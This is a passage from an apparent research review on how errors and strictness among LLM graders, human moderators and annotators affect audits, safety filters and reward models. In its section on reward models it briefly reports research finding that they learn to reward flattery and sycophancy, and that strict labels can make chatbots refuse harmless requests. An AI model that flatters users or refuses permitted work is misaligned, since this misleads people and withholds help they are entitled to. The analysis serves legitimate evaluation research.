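$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right].$$

With $n$ independent graders it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the group is worth:

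$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Scarinci and colleagues combined seven models with three sets of instructions to get 21 graders. The graders' errors had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.36$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 21 divided by 8.2, or about 2.6. Another 21 graders of the same kind would raise it only to about 2.7, and it could not exceed $1/\rho$, about 2.8, however many were added. Varying the models helped more than varying the instructions. Three models with one set of instructions each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three sets.

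Voting can still be useful when $n_{\text{eff}}$ is low. In the shop data, no single grader did better than the majority of the 21. But in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

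*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included safety data in the form of 300 pairs of responses for which a human-labeled dataset records the better one. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Individually, they were right 71 percent of the time on average, while their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time. A mixed group of eleven models, including five much weaker open ones, was equivalent to 3.1 independent graders, and its majority vote was right 71 percent of the time.

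The reference labels may account for some of the correlation between the graders' errors. If three graders never made a mistake but 5 percent of the reference labels were wrong, all three would appear to err on the same 5 percent of cases, and their errors would have a correlation of 1. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 percent of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on ten weaker graders that were right less than two thirds of the time. Wrong labels matter more for accurate graders, which make few errors of their own. Where the rules leave a case open, the graders may also interpret them in the same way but differently from the annotators, which would look like a shared error.

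Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the results of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because the researchers checked its human labels and found them largely reliable. On some requests, its four automated graders were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong. When three of them were wrong about a response, the fourth usually was too.

Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses and had ten graders vote on each pair. The difference between the better and the worse responses was statistically significant in 79 percent of the samples when they counted every vote as an independent observation, but in 52 percent when they counted each pair once. A red team that wants a more precise attack success rate therefore gains more from testing additional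 requests than from adding graders.

Adding graders also does nothing about strictness that they share, like that of Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models on hate speech.

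## Studies of working content moderation

Platforms check their moderators by having auditors decide a sample of the same cases again. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, a short paper from Google, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) warn that the auditors' judgment varies too. Suppose a moderator and an auditor each get 5 percent of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens in 9.5 percent of cases. If the company treats the auditor as always right, it will report almost twice the moderator's real error rate. If both learned the same misreading of a rule, the audit won't reveal it.

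Yang and colleagues tried out several statistical tests on invented data, in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. The results therefore show nothing about Google's reviewers. For each question, the team calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. It was 0.65 for the first question and only 0.09 for the third, which they take as a sign that the third question may be flawed.

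Kappa can also be low when nearly all the answers are the same. If each reviewer answers "yes" for 5 percent of products, two reviewers will agree on 90.5 percent of products by chance. A kappa of 0.09 then means they agree on 91.4 percent. An auditor should look at the raw agreement before rewriting the question.

Another test checks whether the answers to a question are related to the final classification. The t-test and the analysis of variance check whether review teams' error rates differ by more than chance would explain. This comparison is fair only if the teams reviewed the same products or products assigned at random.

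Yang and colleagues also consider reviewers who can see an earlier reviewer's verdict, which may influence their own. Where an experiment isn't possible, they suggest a difference-in-differences analysis. Suppose a team stops showing its reviewers the earlier verdict, and the rate at which they disagree with it rises from 6 to 11 percent. In a team that changed nothing, the rate rises from 6 to 8 percent over the same months. The estimated effect of hiding the verdict is 5 minus 2, or 3 percentage points. This assumes that the rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both teams.

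Some platforms audit raters by checking whether they agree with other raters. On Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, users rate the notes that other users write. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), contributors gain influence when their ratings match the eventual consensus and lose influence, or even the right to take part, when they don't. This should weed out careless raters, but it also rewards people for guessing how others will rate.

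*Venire* (2024) describes a program that learns from a Reddit moderation team's log how each member tends to decide, and recommends that a panel review a case when it predicts the members would disagree. Panels assigned this way improved consistency significantly more than randomly assigned ones. But an auditor can't use the disagreement rate on those panels to estimate the rate for the whole queue, because the program selects cases where it expects disagreement.

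### Appeals and reversals

Appealed decisions are also not typical of all decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints, but the reversal rate is not the same as the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 100 authors whose posts were wrongly removed, 40 appeal, as do 60 of the other 900. The appeal reviewers restore 30 of the 40 wrongly removed posts and, by mistake, 6 of the other 60. The platform has then reversed 36 percent of appealed removals and 3.6 percent of all removals, although 10 percent of all removals were wrong. None of these figures includes harmful posts that moderators left up.

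Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, publishes its decisions on posts that users report. For *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, Zhao and Hu (2025) collected eleven million of these cases from 2012 to 2021. Juries of verified experts heard 25,489 appeals and reversed 1.4 percent of them. The low rate may mean that the first decisions were mostly right or that the experts were reluctant to overrule them. Fewer than 1 percent of decisions were appealed, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the rest.

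Weibo ignored more than half of all reports and ruled on or dismissed about 41 percent itself. It sent about 2 percent to juries, mostly of ordinary users and mainly between 2012 and 2014. The juries look stricter or more lenient than Weibo's staff depending on how one counts the reports Weibo dismissed. The table shows how often the reporting user won, leaving out ignored reports.

| Type of report | Weibo, leaving out dismissals | Weibo, counting dismissals as losses | Juries |
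|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | 99.8% | about 67% | 97.3% |
| Harassment | 97.2% | about 14% | 92.6% |
| Misinformation | 99.9% | about 17% | 90.2% |

The juries look more lenient toward the accused if dismissals are left out, and much stricter if they are counted. In Zhao and Hu's regression, which apparently counts dismissals as losses, juries favored the reporting user more in several types of case. Neither comparison is fair, because Weibo chose which cases to forward and the juries never saw the ones it dismissed. Fischman similarly had to choose whether to count abandoned asylum claims, but the New York judges had at least received comparable applicants.

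### Who the moderators are

Users often suspect moderators of favoring their own group. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, sellers complained that the volunteer juries deciding refund disputes consisted mostly of buyers. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, tested for this bias using 6.2 million votes on more than 630,000 disputes. Taobao assigned disputes to jurors almost at random and several jurors voted on each, so the researchers could compare how buyers and sellers voted on the same case.

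Jurors who were sellers were about 10 percent more likely than jurors who were buyers to vote for the seller. Among jurors with no experience, the gap was as large as 23 percentage points, but it was 95 percent smaller at the median level of experience. The gap also narrowed with experience when Kwan and colleagues followed the same jurors over time, so it did not narrow only because biased jurors quit.

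In simulations, the bias changed the outcome of no more than 2 percent of disputes. Raising the number of votes needed to win from 7 to 16 reduced the number of affected outcomes by only 4 to 17 percent, partly because larger panels included more inexperienced jurors. Sending close cases to experienced jurors reduced that number by at least 40 percent. The study is unusual in combining quasi-random assignment, overlap and real decisions, although it covers refund disputes rather than harm judgments.

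Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied how a moderation team's demographics affect which users it protects. They used 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters were 16,221 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After adjusting for age, education and politics, Chen and Lee found that women wanted to remove 33 percent of comments, while men wanted to remove 30 percent of the same comments. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39 percent, Black respondents 35 percent and Hispanic respondents 33 percent, all more than White respondents.

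The researchers then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. They used each group's toxicity ratings to measure how much the removals lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments. As men's share of the team rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction according to women's ratings fell from 22.5 to 12 percent.

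| Simulated team | Reduction for men | Reduction for women |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Matches the US population | 14.9% | 17.5% |

Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents got a smaller reduction than others until they made up more than about 40 percent of the team. Black respondents got the smallest reduction of any racial group under almost every mix.

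A three-point difference in strictness seems too small to halve women's protection. Women and men may object to different comments, but part of the effect could be an artifact of the calculation. Each comment has only about five ratings, so a woman who removes a comment may be one of two or three women whose ratings are averaged to represent women's view of it. Her removals would then seem to protect women even if women and men had identical standards. Leaving her own rating out of the average would correct this, much as leniency studies leave out the case at hand. Chen and Lee don't say in their methods section whether the simulation does this.

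The simulation also counts only the toxicity that removals prevent, not the loss of harmless comments that people would have wanted to keep, so it can't show which team makes the best decisions overall. The raters were also applying their own standards, whereas paid moderators have a policy to follow.

In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) told Mechanical Turk workers that a real website was banning political content, and asked them which tweets were political. The tweets came from a Russian disinformation campaign, and two members of the research team had worked out the correct labels. Workers correctly labeled 83 to 84 percent of the tweets from accounts aimed at conservatives, but only 69 to 73 percent of those from accounts aimed at liberals.

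A worker's party had no significant effect on accuracy. That doesn't rule out political bias, because Republicans could be lenient toward conservative tweets and Democrats toward liberal ones while both made the same number of errors. The study's statistical model couldn't detect this because it didn't include a test of whether the effect of party depended on the kind of tweet.

They also report that politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of labeling a tweet correctly. This result is hard to trust. Under their rule, a team labels a tweet political if any member does, so it should catch at least as many political tweets as any member would alone. Yet they report that individuals caught about 70 percent of political tweets, while teams caught between 35 and 41 percent. The participant counts are also inconsistent. The researchers hired 627 people and excluded 190 who refused consent,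 which leaves at most 437, but they report results for 468.

Some evidence suggests political bias in real comment removals. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Justin Huang and two colleagues studied more than a hundred Reddit communities. They found that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. People may also write ruder comments in a forum whose politics they dislike, so the accuracy of the estimated bias depends on how well the researchers could compare otherwise similar comments.

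### Comments on either side of a threshold

A biased or overly strict moderator matters more if removals change how people behave afterwards. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) measured this effect on Facebook without relying on differences between moderators. A classifier scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold from readers who haven't chosen to see all comments. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns the people who wrote them.

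A comment that scores just above the higher threshold is much like one that scores just below it. If their authors behave differently afterwards, the deletion is the likely reason. The threshold isn't absolute, because user reports can bring down comments below it and other systems can protect comments above it. The estimate is therefore a ratio:

$$\text{effect of deletion}=\frac{\text{jump in later violations at the threshold}}{\text{jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold}}.$$

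The data cover 412 million comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. Few were close enough to the threshold to be useful, and the main estimate for first-time offenders uses 162,149 users. In the table, a violation is a comment that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Author's violations in the next week | 0.23 | −0.12 |
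| Author's comments in the next week | 13 | −4.6 |
| Later violations in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

The first two rows cover first-time offenders, and the last two cover threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion. First-time offenders' violations fell by about half, partly because they posted about a third less. Their violations per comment fell by roughly a quarter.

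When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out the original author's comments, the drop in violations in the short threads was almost as large (0.88). So other people in the thread also broke the rules less, possibly because there was no longer a threat to reply to. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

The researchers describe the effect on authors' rule-breaking as long-lasting. Authors had 0.12 fewer violations after one week and 0.19 fewer after four, so about three fifths of the reduction came in the first week. The four-week estimate comes from fewer users and is less precise, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect in the second month. Measured violations would also fall if some authors learned to word threats so that Facebook's systems missed them.

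Hiding comments had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Comments just below the deletion threshold are usually already hidden, so the study compares deleting a comment with hiding it, rather than with leaving it fully visible.

The ratio has the same form as in a leniency design, which divides by the gap in removal rates between moderators. But the Facebook estimate applies to comments near one score, while a leniency estimate applies to posts that some moderators would remove and others would leave up. A platform therefore needs the Facebook estimate if it wants to lower its automatic threshold slightly, and a leniency estimate if it wants its lenient moderators to be stricter.

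The threshold design also avoids some of the problems with human moderators. The classifier acts at once and doesn't write longer explanations for some authors than for others. Monotonicity is easy to accept because a higher score should never make deletion less likely. But the same threshold applies to every comment, so the design can't measure how much moderation decisions depend on who the moderator is.

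### Lenient and strict jurors on Weibo

At least one leniency study of content moderation now exists, though Chyn and colleagues list none. In *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation*, Zhao and Hobbs (2025) studied Weibo's user juries from 2012 to 2014. Weibo assigned jurors at random, so some reported users faced stricter juries by chance. Being condemned by a jury made reported users post far fewer offensive terms, but only briefly. Zhao and Hobbs found no such drop among women, whose juries were largely male. They connect this with earlier evidence that people respond less to sanctions from outside their own group.

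Juries vary less in strictness than individual moderators do. Sina Weibo's rules called for 21 randomly drawn jurors in ordinary disputes. If individual jurors' rates of voting against the accused had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard deviation of the average rates of such juries would be only about 4.4 points. A study of juries therefore needs many more cases than a study of moderators who decide alone.

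Strict jurors also rarely changed the verdict, since reported users lost 97 percent of the verbal abuse cases that went to juries. The number of votes against a user probably varied more than the verdict. Jurors' votes were public, and each juror posted a reason, so the estimate may reflect public disapproval more than the official penalty. A paid reviewer who removes a post without comment might not have the same effect.

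No comparable study of paid platform reviewers seems to exist. Researchers would need a record of every case a reviewer received, including skipped cases and posts left up, with the queue and time for each. They would also need the earlier violations of each post's author for balance tests, the author's later posts, and any warnings, suspensions and delays.

Weibo published much of this for its juries, but other platforms have reasons to keep such records private. The records contain personal information about users and staff. A company may also face legal risk if its reviews are inconsistent, as Yang and colleagues note, and a leniency study begins by documenting that inconsistency.

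Platforms also hesitate to run experiments, because leaving some posts unmoderated could expose people to harm. A leniency study avoids this problem by using differences between reviewers in decisions they have already made. The Facebook study suggests a way to arrange access to the data. Cheng worked at Meta, the other two researchers were at a Swiss university, and they analyzed data from which Meta had removed users' identities. A platform could likewise replace each reviewer's name with a code, since researchers only need to know which decisions came from the same person.

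## Training experiments

Records of moderators' decisions could show how a removal affects the author of a post, but a court-style study can't directly tell a developer who buys labels whether strict annotators produce a strict model. Each defendant in Miami-Dade had a separate outcome, because a court later convicted that person or didn't. When a strict annotator flags the answer that quotes the leaflet, the developer trains one model on that label and thousands of others. The finished filter may well block history lessons, but nobody can trace that to one label.

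Assigning answers to annotators at random doesn't solve this. Suppose Ada and Ben each label a random half of 10,000 answers, and Ada flags 30 percent while Ben flags 10 percent. A filter trained on both halves will probably flag about 20 percent, but with only one filter, there is nothing to compare it with. Each annotator's labels also affect how the filter treats the other's answers. For example, Ada's label on the leaflet changes how the filter treats a similar answer that Ben passed.

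Researchers can at least estimate a single label's effect mathematically. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this for reward models, which learn from people's choices between two responses and then score a chatbot's responses during training. They calculate how the model's error on a set of reference examples would change if label $i$ counted slightly more:

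$$\mathcal I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{ref}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ measures how the loss on label $i$ changes with the model's parameters, $H$ measures how steeply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, and $\nabla L_{\text{ref}}$ measures how the reference error changes with the parameters. A positive value means the label increases the reference error.

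Min and colleagues flipped 4 to 7 percent of the labels in sets of 15,000 so that the flipped labels favored long or flattering responses. Their method found these labels better than GPT-4o and several other detectors did. It also flagged 100 labels in the original data, and human reviewers judged 47 of them wrong. However, the method calculates the effect of a tiny change to one fitted model, and its assumptions don't strictly hold for neural networks. Someone also has to label the reference examples, and Ada's labels will appear to damage the model if that person is lenient, while Ben's will if that person is strict.

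### Splitting the annotators into pools

A more direct remedy is to train a separate model for each group of annotators. The developer splits the annotators at random into pools, has every pool label the same items, trains one model on each pool's labels from the same starting point, and compares the models on new items. If 60 annotators form six pools and each pool labels the same 5,000 items, the developer has 30,000 labels but only six pools to compare.

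Training adds its own randomness, for instance through the order of the examples, so two models can differ even if they learned from identical labels. Suppose a developer compares two kinds of pool, with $G$ pools of each kind and $R$ training runs per pool. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation between pools of the same kind and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs on the same labels. The standard error of the difference is

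$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{G}\left(\sigma_p^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}\right)}.$$

If the models' flag rates vary by 2 points between pools and 3 points between runs, ten runs on a single pool of each kind give a standard error of 3.1 points. Using five pools of each kind, with two runs per pool, takes the same computing time and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

Random pools of annotators, like Weibo's juries, will vary much less in strictness than individuals do. The developer can create a larger contrast by first testing all annotators on the same items and sorting them into strict and lenient pools, but the strict annotators may also be less skilled. Alternatively, the developer can randomly assign some pools instructions that make annotators stricter, but the instructions may also change how carefully annotators read.

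Some projects divide the labeling in a way that makes any such comparison impossible. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six students labeled prompts that automatic classifiers had found hard to place, with average predicted probabilities between 0.35 and 0.65. The researchers split this range into six bands and assigned one to each student. A high flag rate in one band could therefore come from the prompts or from the student, and a model trained on these labels will learn both effects together. All six students also labeled 30 shared prompts, but a flag rate from 30 prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Assigning the prompts at random would have avoided this problem with no extra labor.

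A pool of automatic classifiers costs less than a pool of human annotators. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) combined three automatic safety classifiers to label training data for new filters, because the three often disagreed about the same request or response. Training a separate filter on each classifier's labels would show how much of this disagreement carries over to the filters.

### Strict labels and careless labels

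Strict annotators and careless ones should affect a filter differently. The table is for a hypothetical filter that learns exactly what share of its annotators would flag each item. It compares average annotators with strict ones, whose severity is +1 on the Rasch scale, and with careless ones, who apply the average standard but randomly give the opposite label 15 percent of the time.

| Average annotators who would flag the item | Filter's score from strict labels | Filter's score from careless labels |
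|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% |
| 30% | 54% | 36% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 70% | 86% | 64% |
| 90% | 96% | 78% |

If a filter blocks everything scored above 50 percent, training it on strict labels makes it block items that only 27 percent of average annotators would flag. Careless labels move scores closer to the cutoff without shifting the cutoff itself. An item that should score 30 percent scores 36 instead, so with limited training data the filter will misclassify it more often.

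Random labeling errors leave the boundary between allowed and blocked content unchanged only if the cutoff is 50 percent. A cautious developer might instead block anything with a score above 20 percent. With careless labels, a true share $q$ becomes $0.15+0.7q$, which exceeds 20 percent once $q$ exceeds about 7 percent. The filter would be far stricter than the developer intended, even though none of the annotators were strict.

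Labels can also mislead someone who uses them to measure an effect, and there too the kind of error matters. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more side effects than an older one, with 10,000 patients and a true effect of 1.0. Three invented annotators read the patients' records:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
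|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses side effects of the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly misses side effects of the old drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators both produce larger errors than the careless one, in opposite directions. For the last annotator the margin is small, 0.43 against 0.38, so random errors are not harmless here. The simulation concerns a statistical estimate and doesn't involve training a model on the labels. A red team has the same problem as the drug researcher if its grader makes different errors on the two chatbots being compared.

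Yang and Wang found a similar problem in real data from a trial of a reading program with 5,494 pupils. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 when humans scored the essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight language models that scored them instead. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one.

### Filters trained on stricter labels

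For filters that learn from yes-or-no labels, the evidence suggests that leniency shifts the line between what they flag and what they allow. The clearest case is *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023), which varied the question that annotators answered. One group said whether certain features were present, such as obscene language in a comment, and the researchers counted any feature as a violation. Another group read the rule against those features and said whether the item broke it. For the history teacher's answer, the first group would say whether it contains a slur, and the second would say whether it breaks a rule against slurs.

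Asking participants to describe the items produced more violations than asking them to judge violations directly, although logically the two questions should give the same result. The researchers used four invented codes, covering office clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, and collected 20 labels per item from each group for 2,000 items per code. The gap between the groups was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Participants who judged violations seem to have given close cases the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because a false accusation seemed worse to them than a wrong description. This leniency would correspond to a higher cutoff in the bail model.

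In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels wrongly flagged more items than models trained on direct judgments of violation. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from randomly corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels. In the comments, the gap between the two models' flag rates was about 13 percentage points for comments that mention men and 15 for those that mention women, which is wider than the gap in the labels. The gap can widen because a filter's output is either yes or no. If the share of annotators who flag a comment rises from 46 to 54 percent, the labels shift by 8 points, but the filter's output changes from no to yes.

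In this experiment, the feature question made the labels stricter, whereas an auditor cares about strict annotators. But the model is trained only on the labels, so it will learn the same thing from strict annotators if they flag the same extra items.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, varied strictness directly by simulating annotators. They used 3,000 real tweets and the share of people who had called each one offensive. Simulated mild annotators flagged each tweet with a probability up to 30 percentage points below that share, and strict ones with a probability up to 30 points above it. A balanced pool had six of each. One unbalanced pool had nine mild annotators and three strict ones, which lowered the average probability of flagging a tweet by up to 15 points.

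Eckman and colleagues trained a small language model five times on each pool's labels. The predicted probabilities were further from the true shares with the unbalanced pools, and the error grew as the two types of annotator differed more. Duplicating the strict annotators' labels until both types counted equally reduced the error to the balanced pool's level. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the results were unstable and the correction didn't help, except on the most ambiguous tweets.

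Yet the models' F1 scores for offensive language barely changed. F1 is a common measure of accuracy, equal to twice the number of harmful posts caught divided by the sum of the posts flagged and the posts that are harmful. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are harmful. One filter flags 320 posts, 240 of them harmful, for an F1 of 0.77. A milder filter flags 240 posts, 210 of them harmful, for an F1 of 0.78. The milder filter flags a quarter fewer posts and misses 90 harmful ones instead of 60, but a developer who looks only at F1 will see almost no change.

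### Different screens and different people

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, came closer to the split-pool design with real people. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task. In each version, three annotators labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. One version showed both questions on one screen. The others asked them on separate screens, in different orders, or had people go through all their tweets once for each question.

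The layout changed how strict annotators were. They flagged the least on the single screen, where 51.6 percent of labels marked offensive language and 26.8 percent marked hate speech, compared with highs of 59.0 and 33.5 percent among the other versions. Kern and colleagues then trained the language model BERT ten times on each version's labels and tested the resulting models on 750 other tweets.

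The models' accuracy hardly depended on the version. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of offensive tweets caught and the share of other tweets left unflagged, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 for offensive language and from 0.68 to 0.70 for hate speech. Models also did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others, though they might have if each had learned how strict its own annotators were. On their own, these results show almost no effect of strictness on the models. But balanced accuracy, like F1, can miss such an effect, because a stricter model gains on one share what it loses on the other. Kern and colleagues don't report how often each model flagged tweets, the figure that would show whether stricter labels produced stricter models.

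For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority labels of different versions, and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the models' predictions. A good part of the disagreement between labels therefore seems to have been noise that training averaged out. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four (0.68 to 0.75) than they did with each other (at least 0.86). Some of that difference would probably remain between models trained on labels from two groups of annotators who used identical screens. The ten runs can't show how much, since they repeat the training on the same people's labels.

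Pools with similar average strictness can still produce different models. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of raters on the same 25,500 news comments, with five people from each pool rating each comment. The pools were African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. The odds of a toxic rating were about 4 percent lower in the control pool than in the LGBTQ pool, and the African American pool didn't differ detectably from the control pool. But the African American and LGBTQ pools each differed from the control pool by at least one point on a four-point scale on about 12 percent of comments, rating some more toxic and others less.

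The researchers trained one model per pool. A comment that supported "the LGBT cause" and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin got a toxicity score of 0.52 from the control model and 0.12 from the LGBTQ model. A comment that mocked the acronym got 0.34 from the control model and 0.66 from the LGBTQ model. These differences are among the largest, so they aren't typical, and some of the gap may be chance because each pool had only one model. The pattern still makes sense, because people who know how a group talks about itself can more easily tell support from ridicule. An auditor who compared only the models' average scores would miss this pattern.

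### Reward models and chatbots

Chatbot training often uses comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels, and then general strictness may cancel out. A reward model gives response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and predicts how often people prefer it to response $y'$ from the difference between the two scores. If a strict annotator marks every response down by the same amount $s$, the difference stays the same:

$$\big(r(y)-s\big)-\big(r(y')-s\big)=r(y)-r(y').$$

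Annotator strictness does affect the trained chatbot if it means giving harm more weight than usefulness. A strict annotator will then more often pick a polite refusal over the answer that quotes the leaflet. A developer should therefore look for the effect in how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a suitable comparison. The researchers relabeled a well-known set of human preferences with an automatic, rule-based method and trained a second reward model on the new labels. They then tested both models on a benchmark that separates requests a chatbot should refuse from harmless ones it should answer. The model trained on the human labels scored 96.1 percent on the requests to refuse and 95.8 percent on the harmless ones. Labels that are only stricter should raise the first score and lower the second, while more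 skillful labels should raise both.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained chatbots on different groups' ratings. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged an uncensored model's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on each group's ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times as much. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black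 participants'.

This looks like a small shift in the threshold, with a p-value of 0.002 for toxicity. But all seven models in each group learned from the same people's ratings. The p-value therefore shows that the gap would probably recur in another model trained on those ratings, but it is little evidence that the gap would recur with other women and men. Each person also rated only five randomly drawn answers, so the groups rated partly different answers. The study had 138 Black participants, so each side of that comparison has at most 690 ratings. And because people weren't randomly assigned to these groups, the effect of strictness can't be separated from other differences between the groups.

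The same study contains some evidence of blurring. Answers had about three raters each, and the researchers tried several ways of dealing with disagreement:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

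Averaging the ratings discards the disagreement between raters, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This weakens the case for Ali and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement carries a signal worth preserving. The gap between the average and a single rater's rating may simply be because one person's mistakes and quirks make the labels noisier and the training weaker. Unanimous answers probably did worst because raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, which left few to train on.

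Reward models can amplify other biases in their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features such as length had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences but +0.36 with the preferences of trained models. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labeled responses under written principles that discourage flattery, and the reward model trained on its labels still rewarded flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a balanced set of topics doesn't prevent this. If annotators tend to prefer whichever answer agrees with the user, prompts from both sides of a debate train the model to reward agreement. None of this work measures strictness about harm, but it shows that a labeler's habits can reach the model even when the instructions are clear.

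### When the annotator changes

All of these experiments treat an annotator's habits as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress can change those habits. Annotators who spend weeks reading about abuse and suicide may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Annotators at the same outsourcing firm work under the same conditions, so their preferences may shift in the same direction.

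The argument starts with simple arithmetic. If stress affects a share $f$ of the labels and moves the preference for one response by $\delta$, the average preference moves by $f\delta$. With 20 percent of labels and a shift of 15 points, a preference of 50 percent becomes 53. A reward model that fits this exactly will score the favored response higher by

$$\Delta r=\log\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx 0.12.$$

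Training the chatbot then multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. A small shift in the labels can therefore cause a large shift in the chatbot's behavior, if the reward model fits perfectly and training reaches its theoretical optimum.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation doesn't make the average shift larger, though, and more labels won't remove a shift in one direction.

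Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show mathematically that stress could matter, but their numbers are illustrative and they have collected no data. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses. One of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for unconditional comfort grows with exposure to disturbing material. Only companies could check this, using their own records. Another is that affected chatbots are unusually comforting about grief or loneliness but not about neutral topics.

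The planned pilot would run 200 prompts through three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It would test whether the measures of comforting language are reliable, not whether stress has any effect. The stages differ in many ways besides the annotators. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in the middle stage, and it doesn't get distressed by its workload in any sense the theory covers.

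A developer could easily overlook such a shift, because the predictions of a reward model that learned it will closely match test labels from the same annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a partial safeguard. The researchers used about 40 contractors for training data and evaluation, and hired separate labelers, who produced no training data, to check whether they also liked the model's outputs. This can reveal habits specific to the first group, but not habits both groups share because they work under similar conditions.

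Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing annotators' choices under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. A developer whose annotators already handle disturbing material could instead randomize the order of their existing batches, so that some annotators judge a set of ordinary responses before the disturbing material and others judge the same set after it. The developer could then train a separate model on each group's labels to see whether any difference between the labels carries over to the models.

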